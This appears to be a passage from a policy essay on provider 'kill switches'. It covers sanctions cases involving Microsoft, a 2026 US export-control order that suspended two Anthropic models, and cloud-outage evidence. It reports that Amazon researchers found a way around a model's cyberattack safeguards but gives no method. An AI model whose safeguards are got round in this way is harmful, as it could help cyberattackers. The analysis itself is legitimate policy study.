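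EU sanctions can have the same effect through different legal wording. An EU asset freeze forbids making "funds or economic resources" available to a listed party. Economic resources are assets other than money that someone could use to obtain money, goods or services. European Commission guidance, which Christakis quotes, says that "labour and services can be considered as economic resources", so a provider could break the freeze by keeping a listed customer's email running. The ban covers people in the EU and companies formed there, including the European subsidiaries of American companies.

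### Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a small Dutch lender with 23,000 private account holders. Russia's Alfa Bank owned 78% of it, according to *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (Wessels, 2023). After Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain sanctioned Alfa Bank on March 24, 2022, and the United States sanctioned both Alfa Bank and Amsterdam Trade Bank on April 6. Each country allowed a 30-day transition period, according to *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), a letter from the Dutch central bank (DNB) to the finance minister. The EU had sanctioned some of Alfa Bank's ultimate owners but not Amsterdam Trade Bank.

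To distance itself from Moscow, Amsterdam Trade Bank publicly blamed Russia for the war and, with the central bank's approval, removed its sanctioned shareholders' influence over its policy. In the Fruehauf case of 1965, the US Treasury had dropped its claim once a French administrator took control from the American owners. A change in who ran the Dutch bank made no such difference in 2022, because the US had put the bank itself on its sanctions list.

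Microsoft shut down Amsterdam Trade Bank's IT environment, including staff email, eight days before the bankruptcy, according to *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, an account by the Dutch law firm VBK. This was about a week after the US put the bank on its sanctions list, and the bank's trustees later complained that Microsoft could have waited until early May. Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw its cloud storage. American software companies announced that on May 6 they would end licenses the bank needed for its daily business. An IT company that connected the bank to SEPA, the European system for euro payments, also withdrew, according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked the accounts the bank held with them, and other banks refused its payments.

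An attempt to sell the bank collapsed on the evening of April 21. The next day the bank asked an Amsterdam court to declare it bankrupt, and the court did. Job van Hooff, one of the two trustees the court appointed, called the bank "quite solvent and liquid" in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank* (2022).

In its petition to the court, as the central bank summarized it, the bank emphasized payments as well as software. A bank that can't send or receive money will fail even if its email works. Some accounts still blame the cloud companies almost entirely. The Dutch trade publication Computable wrote that the bank failed when Microsoft and Amazon sealed off its cloud, but Amazon had only given notice. The software losses mattered mostly because they ruled out an orderly closure. The bank had wanted to wind itself down and pay everyone back, but it found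 no other supplier able and willing to step in quickly. The Dutch deposit guarantee repaid depositors instead, with €641 million, or 95% of the guaranteed deposits, paid out within a month, according to DNB's *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024).

### How the trustees got the bank's data back

The trustees had to find out what the bank owned and why it had failed, but the mailboxes, board minutes and internal reports were largely on Microsoft's servers. They set up a foundation outside the sanctioned group to hold the bank's data and assets, so that suppliers could deal with the foundation instead of a sanctioned company. Amazon agreed and prepared to release 44 terabytes. Microsoft regarded the foundation as a blatant attempt to evade sanctions, and told the trustees to ask the American and European authorities for an exemption. The trustees' lawyer expected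 that to take at least six months.

The trustees sued under a 2017 Dutch rule that requires anyone holding a bankrupt company's records to hand them over in readable form. On May 3, a judge in Amsterdam gave Microsoft's Irish subsidiary 48 hours to open the bank's cloud environment and forbade it to delete anything. The penalty was €10 million for each day of delay and for each deletion, up to €100 million. The judge thought it implausible that cooperating would expose Microsoft to any serious risk. He also accused the company of playing hide-and-seek over which of its subsidiaries the trustees should sue.

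Two days later, OFAC's *General License No. 32* (2022) permitted transactions needed to wind down dealings with the bank until July 12. That same day, van Hooff said a deal with Microsoft was almost done and that he didn't expect a fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022).

VBK suspects that Microsoft may have waited for a judgment so that it could justify itself to the sanctions authorities. There is no proof of this, but it would have been sensible, because a company facing conflicting demands from two governments is safer acting under a court order than voluntarily.

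The Dutch judge had far more effect on Microsoft than the French government had on the Dresser computer in Pittsburgh, but he demanded less. He ordered Microsoft to give liquidators access to records, which is close to a disclosure order. He didn't order it to keep serving a working bank, and the bank had already stopped operating by then. Speed matters even when only records are at stake. According to FlightGlobal, the British cargo airline CargoLogicAir lost access to Microsoft's services because of sanctions, which led to the deletion of financial records. Its administrators needed the records to collect debts owed to the airline and had to press Microsoft to recover them.

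### The prosecutor's email

Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the ICC in The Hague, was the first person listed under President Trump's February 2025 sanctions order on the court, which the United States has never joined. He was listed because of the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft-hosted email account.

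Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told journalists in June that the company's actions had not involved ending services to the court, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His statement contradicted the Associated Press story less directly than it seemed to, because he was talking about services to the court as a whole and the story was about one person's account.

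On February 10, 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs on the Business and Trade Committee that ending Khan's access had been the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). One MP replied that Khan would hardly have chosen to stop using his own account. Milward answered that the court controls which of its users have email, just as Parliament's IT service does for MPs.

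Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologized to the committee and asked it to correct the record. Chavez writes that the correction followed reports that Microsoft had warned the court it would lose all service unless it disconnected Khan. Microsoft still maintains that it never suspended services to the ICC and that the court decided on user access.

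Nobody disputes that the United States sanctioned Khan, that he lost the account, or that Microsoft and the court were in contact throughout. The dispute is over who disabled the account and under how much pressure. If Microsoft did give the court an ultimatum, it matters little whose administrator disabled the account, and Microsoft threatened to do more than Khan's listing required. The court itself was not under sanctions at the time, so only services for Khan's benefit were clearly a problem, and Microsoft could presumably have blocked just his account.

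It seems Microsoft could not have refused. The Dutch government said in written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that American companies have to comply when the United States sanctions a person or entity.

### Leaving Microsoft, and the listing of the whole court

By October 2025 the ICC had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with Open Desk, an open-source package developed for German public authorities, according to the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025). Eleven months later it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). Office software was only part of the court's dependence on American companies. A court official had estimated that more than 90% of its work at the start of 2025 depended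 on them directly or indirectly, according to *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), an explainer from the Asser Institute, a research institute in The Hague.

Moving to European suppliers didn't remove the risk either. In September 2026, the Dutch company ProcoliX, which sells cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews (2026). A Dutch company has no American parent to give it orders, but it may use American software, hold accounts at banks that need dollars, or fear being sanctioned itself for helping a sanctioned party. By then the United States had sanctioned more than a dozen current and former court staff, including half of the sitting judges, according to Quell (2026), in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*.

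On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the ICC itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to ban transactions with the court and cripple its ability to act against Americans. Quell reported in *‘Piece by piece’* (2026) that the sanctions would cut the court off from American technology companies after a six-month wind-down. But the Treasury issued a license the same day that lets American IT companies continue to supply, develop and maintain enterprise software for the court, with no end date. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant revealed the license on October 26, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions where they serve American economic and security interests.

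The license makes the technology cutoff much narrower than Rubio's speech implied. But it came too late for the ProcoliX contracts, and the Treasury can withdraw it at any time. The court therefore still has good reason to avoid American suppliers, even those that may lawfully serve it.

Payments may be the harder problem for the ICC, as they were for Amsterdam Trade Bank. In early November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said it was "challenging" to find a way to keep the court's international payments going, and the government had only weeks left to do so, according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). The Netherlands and seven other American allies have jointly condemned the sanctions, but this has not yet led to much practical help. Britain, one of the eight, said on October 30 that it was still assessing what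 support might be appropriate for those affected, according to UK Parliament's *International Criminal Court* (2026).

### Nayara Energy, July 2025

EU sanctions also interrupted email at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13%. On July 18, 2025, the EU put Nayara on its Russia sanctions list because exports of its refined products helped Russia earn money from oil. Shipping companies and insurers pulled back from doing business with Nayara, and within days of the listing Microsoft suspended the company's Outlook, Teams and other office services.

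Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off without notice. It argued that no American or Indian law required the cutoff, and that Microsoft was applying EU law in India, where it had no force. The Indian government took a similar position, stating that it "does not recognise unilateral sanctions". Shortly before a scheduled hearing, Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services, saying only that it was in discussions with the EU about keeping them going.

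Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, found no public evidence that the EU had ordered Microsoft either to cut the service or to restore it. He thinks a European Microsoft company, or European staff or equipment, probably helped serve Nayara. If so, the EU's asset freeze applied to that part of the service. Separating it from the rest would have taken time, so the safest immediate course was to suspend the whole service and find a lawful arrangement afterwards. This explanation is plausible, and it resembles what Adobe did in Venezuela, except that no one has published an EU license or letter of approval for Nayara.

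It is therefore unclear why Microsoft restored the service. The EU may have privately assured Microsoft that email was allowed. Microsoft may have rearranged the work so that no European took part, or it may have decided that losing the case in Delhi was the greater risk. The Indian court never had to rule on whether a foreign sanctions law could excuse the suspension, the question on which Sensor lost in The Hague in 1982.

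The wording of the EU guidance probably contributed to the confusion. Christakis writes that the EU treats all services as economic resources, but in the sentence he quotes, services only "can be" considered economic resources. Consulting that helps a refinery sell more fuel is a fairly clear case. It is less clear whether an email account qualifies, and a company that has to decide within a day will tend to read "can be" as "are". In April 2025, Microsoft had promised to protect its European customers' services from geopolitical turmoil, but the promise did not cover Nayara, a customer in India.

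### Is Washington's power different in kind?

Christakis concludes from these cases that "many hands can pull a plug". He argues that Europeans are wrong to see the kill switch as only American, since the EU, Britain, India and others all have laws that can interrupt a digital service. Britain's part in Amsterdam Trade Bank's bankruptcy supports his view. When the British wind-down license expired, the bank's British employees had to resign, even though the bank was Dutch and the EU had not put it on its sanctions list.

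Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, expressed the opposing view at the British hearing about Khan, saying that the US government has "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else". Chavez also describes the power to cut off American services as belonging to Washington, and thinks that only Washington can agree to limit it. People who hold this view usually cite the American providers' large market share.

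Market share matters less than it seems to when a government wants to cut off one named customer. Microsoft has offices, staff and billions of dollars of revenue in the EU, and it can't easily give them up to keep serving an Indian refinery. The EU can use these as leverage even though Microsoft is headquartered in Washington State. The government of any large market where a hyperscaler does a lot of business probably has some similar leverage, which is why the Nayara case is so useful to Christakis.

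But market share matters to a customer looking for a replacement. If the EU drives a customer away from Microsoft's European operations, Microsoft may be able to serve it from elsewhere, but if the United States puts the customer on a sanctions list, Microsoft has no part of its cloud that works independently of Americans. Amazon and Google have the same problem, so the customer has to choose among much smaller suppliers while its systems are down, as Amsterdam Trade Bank tried to do.

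The US government can also put pressure on companies that aren't American. In November 2018, SWIFT, the Belgian payment messaging company, suspended some Iranian banks under pressure from American secondary sanctions, and the EU could only express regret. ProcoliX's withdrawal from the ICC is a smaller example. Nothing in the Nayara case suggests that the EU could put similar pressure on an American company with no business in Europe. The American advantage comes less from the cloud market than from the dollar and the US government's readiness to punish foreigners who deal with sanctioned parties, so it would remain even if Europe bought all its computing from European companies.

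Christakis is right that several governments can get a provider to drop a customer, but US sanctions are much harder to escape. The cases also ended differently. Adobe needed a US license to restore its service, and the Dutch trustees reached their deal with Microsoft as a US license arrived, while Nayara got its email back within days without any published permission from the EU. These are only three cases, and the contrast would be weaker if the EU gave an unpublished assurance.

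Milward told the MPs that the United States would gain little by cutting off an ally, because technology is one of its greatest exports. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered that the Americans had been threatening to invade Greenland. Milward's argument is about the likelihood of a broad cutoff, not Washington's ability to impose one. Commercial interest also didn't protect the ICC, whose host state is a close American ally.

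Christakis wants democracies to agree on common rules for sanctions that affect digital services. The rules would define which services a sanctions listing covers, let authorities in different countries coordinate quickly, and protect essential services from interruption. A shared definition might have prevented Nayara from losing email for days. But the United States has the most power to cut customers off, so it would have to give up the most. Chavez's narrower proposal, in which the United States would limit its power only toward trusted partners that meet security conditions, seems more likely to win US support. It would not have helped Amsterdam Trade Bank, and probably not the ICC, because the US government considered both legitimate targets.

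## The June 2026 US order against Anthropic's models

Amsterdam Trade Bank and the ICC lost services because the US government had put particular names on a sanctions list. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department instead applied export controls to a product, telling Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. By late that evening, nobody could use either model, including Americans.

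Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work.

### The letter

On Thursday night, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials were also worried about unauthorized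 Chinese access.

Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 pm, a company source told Axios, the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that it didn't describe. Anthropic had not received a formal order, and it let the deadline pass. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time.

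In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual license before exporting or transferring either model, or giving foreign nationals access to it. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement took effect immediately, whereas OFAC often allows 30 days after a sanctions listing. It covered anyone, anywhere, who wasn't a US citizen or permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

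Anthropic already kept the models from users in adversary countries, but it had no way to restrict access by nationality. A website cannot distinguish a French engineer in San Francisco from an American at the next desk. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that people register with an email address without being asked their nationality, and that a commercial VPN can hide their location.

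Anthropic concluded that it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It posted a suspension notice at 8:50 pm, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made American customers feel the effects of an order aimed at foreigners. But Anthropic risked prosecution if it let the wrong person in, so it would probably have withdrawn the models from everyone even without that motive.

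The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it was enough to make a cyber weapon work, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted.

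Anthropic later tested older and smaller models and found that every one could reproduce the most serious result in the report. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account better than the government's, although Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The government has never published its evidence.

### Removing the models from Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic also sold the models through the three big American clouds. Amazon posted a notice at 9:26 pm, four hours and five minutes after the letter arrived. Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). On June 10, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod had found Fable 5 in only two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5"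 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 the same day in all versions of its coding assistant, Copilot. The timing is less clear for Microsoft's own AI platform, Foundry, and for Google. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record Fable 5's arrival on June 9 but not its removal. Both companies must have removed it, because on June 30 Anthropic promised to re-enable access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. They probably removed it that first evening, when Anthropic was cutting off all users, but only Amazon's removal has a public timestamp.

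Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products found out it was unavailable when it stopped responding. On GitLab, a platform for software developers, everyone who selected the model in the chat tool got an error message. Engineers then removed the model from the menu, and users had to choose another by hand, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026).

A US order to one company in California removed a product from a Swedish cloud region in about four hours, without requiring the agreement of Sweden's government or anyone else outside the United States. Most governments could not have found out what was happening in that time, and conflicts with host states like those in earlier cases had no time to develop.

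But Amazon had to withdraw only one product, which it sold under its own name and could identify at once. It didn't shut down a region or search customers' machines for copies, and it could use the same chips for other models that night. It was also acting on a supplier's request. Anthropic controlled its models closely enough to withdraw them everywhere, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do once people have downloaded the model.

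Anthropic's other models kept running throughout. On June 29, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Microsoft announced the general release of Claude models on Foundry, hosted on its own Azure cloud, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). The episode is therefore little evidence of whether a hyperscaler could stop a workload that its customers wanted to hide.

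### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under that act. The regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods. Commerce usually publishes rules specifying which exports need a license, but it can instead use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a license, without asking for public comment.

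Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to all foreigners everywhere.

In the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, Lutnick cited two provisions, neither of which fits the order easily. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22, Commerce can require licenses for exports that may support military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick applied the restriction to all foreign nationals, and he didn't explain which military intelligence use the models served, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1),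 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Members of Congress later asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section.

Commerce also needed an export to control. Sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, an engineer in Texas who gives controlled jet engine designs to a Chinese colleague there has exported them to China under these rules.

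The dispute is over whether Anthropic "releases" Fable 5 to someone who types a question and reads the answer. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that it probably doesn't, because the user never sees the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), design or source code. When Commerce revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one because such access doesn't reveal the technology. Commerce has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and using a model over the internet is quite similar.

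The government's best answer may be distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. In response, the essay compares distillation to working backward from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to the source code. A skilled person can sometimes do this, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The essay argues that if this possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make giving access to a model a release either.

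This is a good argument about the existing rules, but it doesn't fully answer the policy concern. Commerce was worried about the model's abilities, and someone who distills a model gets some of them without seeing the weights.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more favorable to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He considered three things that Commerce might be controlling, of which the model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.

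Commerce might also control a model's dangerous answers as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model's output could arguably qualify. The broadest option is to control any use of the running model. Rozenshtein had doubts about this too, because export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. Commerce would have to defend a ban on all access as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

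Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before the letter became public. The letter showed that Lutnick had required a license for the models themselves and hadn't mentioned particular answers, which weakens the theory that would have helped the government most. The two analyses are therefore closer than they first appear. Both accept that weights are probably controllable technology, and neither finds clear authority over ordinary remote use.

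Reddie writes that the weights of models like these never leave US territory, but the Stockholm listing may point to an exception. If Amazon ran Fable 5 on machines in Sweden, a copy of the weights had left the US, and sending it there would be an export in the ordinary sense. Commerce could have required a license for that copy without stretching the meaning of "release". The listing doesn't prove that Amazon had a copy in Sweden, since Bedrock can pass a request from one region to machines in another.

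The president's sanctions powers might not have solved the problem. They already support a ban on some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, five months before the letter, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would extend export controls to remote use by letting Commerce require licenses for remote access to controlled items and penalize violations. When the House voted, Commerce didn't consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

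The sponsors were thinking mainly of chips, because a Chinese company that can't buy the most advanced American ones may still be able to rent them in someone else's data center. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, notes that the 2018 Act doesn't explicitly address remote access. After the House vote the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still moving through Congress on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

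Rozenshtein reads the House vote as a sign that existing law may not cover remote use. The vote is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of this, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief that supports the bill, describes the bill as clarifying Commerce's authority over rented computing. The brief also criticizes the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A law written to cover chip rental might not apply to someone who only asks a model questions.

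For the hyperscalers, the bill could matter more than the Anthropic letter. Under the bill, Commerce could require them to get a license before renting controlled chips to whole classes of foreign customers, and it could presumably impose that requirement by letter. This would still be a power to issue cutoff orders, because a customer allowed to rent the chips could run whatever it liked on them.

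### Eighteen days of controls

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same capability, and who in the administration could decide to restore access. They requested answers by June 26 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

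Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company called the harm to its business "existential" and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded the export control statute, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Anthropic didn't join the case. It was negotiating with the government every day and publicly thanked the administration for its partnership.

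On June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the control on Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide it to organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as citing "significant progress" in the talks. A list of approved organizations was much easier to comply with than a nationality rule, because Anthropic knew which organizations were its customers and didn't have to check every employee's passport. If the first letter had included such a list, some American customers might never have lost Mythos 5.

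Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued, ending most of what Legion wanted a judge to stop. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. No statute required these commitments. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary testing framework and, according to the R Street Institute, had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models.

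Anthropic restored its own service worldwide on July 1, Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Access returned less smoothly on Amazon's cloud. Classmethod found Fable 5 listed in five regions that day, including Ireland and Tokyo but no longer Stockholm, and its requests to the model succeeded through Amazon's American route but failed through the global one. Google and Microsoft customers regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

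Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, didn't have to approve an "is informed" letter, and that this one hadn't gone through interagency review. He wouldn't confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, but he insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own assessment of the risks.

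The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer that hears this will probably treat the voluntary framework as compulsory, whether or not a court would uphold another such letter.

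### Allied reactions and Rubio's cable

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while it was evaluating them. Asian technology executives used the interruption to promote their own products. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't keep building on technology "that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government".

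According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Rubio's cable of July 16 didn't mention Anthropic or the June order, but it told American diplomats to reply that "pausing narrow uses" or asking for 30 days of testing before a release was not a kill switch. It also told them to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money.

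"Narrow uses" is a poor description of what happened in June, when hundreds of millions of people lost a model for every purpose, including writing and ordinary programming. The cable's claim that there is no "magic button" is more defensible, because Commerce couldn't switch Fable 5 off itself and Anthropic had let the 90-minute deadline pass that afternoon. But Anthropic began shutting the models down within hours of getting a formal order, even though it disagreed with the reasons and the legal basis was doubtful. A foreign customer's main protection was that Anthropic might refuse or go to court first, and it did neither.

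## The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 and what a provider can stop at once

When Amazon withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it removed one product that it sold under its own name. Stopping customers' machines in every region would be a much bigger step, and a hyperscaler has little reason to try it or to publish how it would work. The best public evidence comes from accidents, because providers then have to tell customers which systems failed and how far the failure spread.

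### Why running machines survive a control-plane failure

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides most of its services into a control plane, which creates and deletes resources, and a data plane, which does the main work, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*. If a customer rents 200 machines in Frankfurt to run a chatbot, the control plane checks the customer's permissions, finds free servers and starts the machines. The data plane answers the chatbot's users, and it can keep doing so without the control plane until the customer wants to change something.

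Cloud engineers try to keep machines running when the control plane fails. They call this static stability, which AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* defines as continuing to operate as normal, without having to make changes, when a dependency fails. For example, Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* says that the control plane for Amazon's rented machines can fail or be shut off without affecting any machine that is already running.

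Isolating regions from each other is a second safeguard. When Amazon was designing its second region, in Ireland, it considered a global network in which customers could read and change the same files from either region, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). It kept the regions separate instead, which limits how far a failure can spread.

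Both choices protect customers from Amazon's mistakes. They also mean that Amazon couldn't stop the chatbot in Frankfurt just by switching off its control plane. Amazon would need a working control plane to send the machines a stop command.

### One policy change in every Google region

*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's report on its outage of June 12, 2025. The failure began in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to a Google service is authorized and within the customer's usage limit, or quota. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control, which reads its rules from a database in that region. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies every change to all the regional databases almost instantly.

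The outage developed as follows, in US Pacific time:

1. On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and installed it region by region. Nothing went wrong, because no existing rule triggered the new code.
2. On June 12, at about 10:45 am, a policy change with blank fields entered the database.
3. Within seconds, Google's systems had copied the change to every region.
4. Each region's Service Control tried to use the missing values, which the new code couldn't handle. It crashed, restarted and crashed again.
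5. Without a working check, Google's services began rejecting requests.

The careful rollout in May didn't prevent the outage, because Google tested the code without the data that would make it fail. Google installed software one region at a time but changed the rules that the software read in all regions at once.

Google (2025) describes the scope of the outage as "Global" and lists more than 70 affected cloud products, including storage, rented machines and the system that manages customers' permissions. The outage also disrupted Gmail and Google Meet. The errors were intermittent, so some requests still succeeded. Machines that customers had already rented kept running, as expected under the design rule.

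But a running machine is of limited use if its programs can't reach other services. Confluent (2025), which runs data-streaming systems on Google's cloud, reported delays in creating new resources and intermittent failures to read and write data on systems that were already running. Its machines were probably working, but some of the services they needed depended on the checks that were failing.

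Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes they had turned off the faulty check everywhere, using an emergency switch, or "red button", that they had built into the new feature. Smaller regions recovered first. In Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google closed the incident seven hours and 27 minutes after it began, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

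The repair is better evidence of central control than the failure is, because engineers deliberately changed how Service Control behaved in every region in well under an hour. The failure spread everywhere in seconds, but an accident doesn't prove that engineers could achieve something useful at the same speed. The repair was easier because the switch already existed and they only wanted to turn off one check.

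Google promised to copy such data to regions gradually in future so that it could catch errors along the way. It also planned to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that services would accept requests if a check broke. These changes make another accidental worldwide refusal of requests less likely, but they could also slow a deliberate one unless Google keeps a faster route for emergencies.

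### Amazon's outage in Northern Virginia

Amazon's outage of October 2025 began in one region, Northern Virginia, at 11:48 pm Pacific time on October 19 and ended at 2:20 pm the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Automatic programs updated DynamoDB's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One program was running late and overwrote a new entry with an old one. Another then deleted the old entry as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

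Rented machines already running in Virginia stayed healthy throughout, but customers had trouble starting new ones until 1:50 pm. Amazon's management software has to keep renewing a lease on each physical server, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. As the leases ran out, customers' machines kept working, but the software needed a new lease before it could change the machines' state. A control-plane failure can therefore interfere with an orderly shutdown as well as a launch.

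Most workloads in other regions kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could still use them. But several functions outside Virginia depended on systems there. For about an hour and a half, some customers got errors when signing in to Amazon's management website in other regions. Users of Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region if they logged in through Amazon's central identity system, because a defect made Redshift send requests to Virginia. Users whose logins were stored on their own Redshift systems were unaffected.

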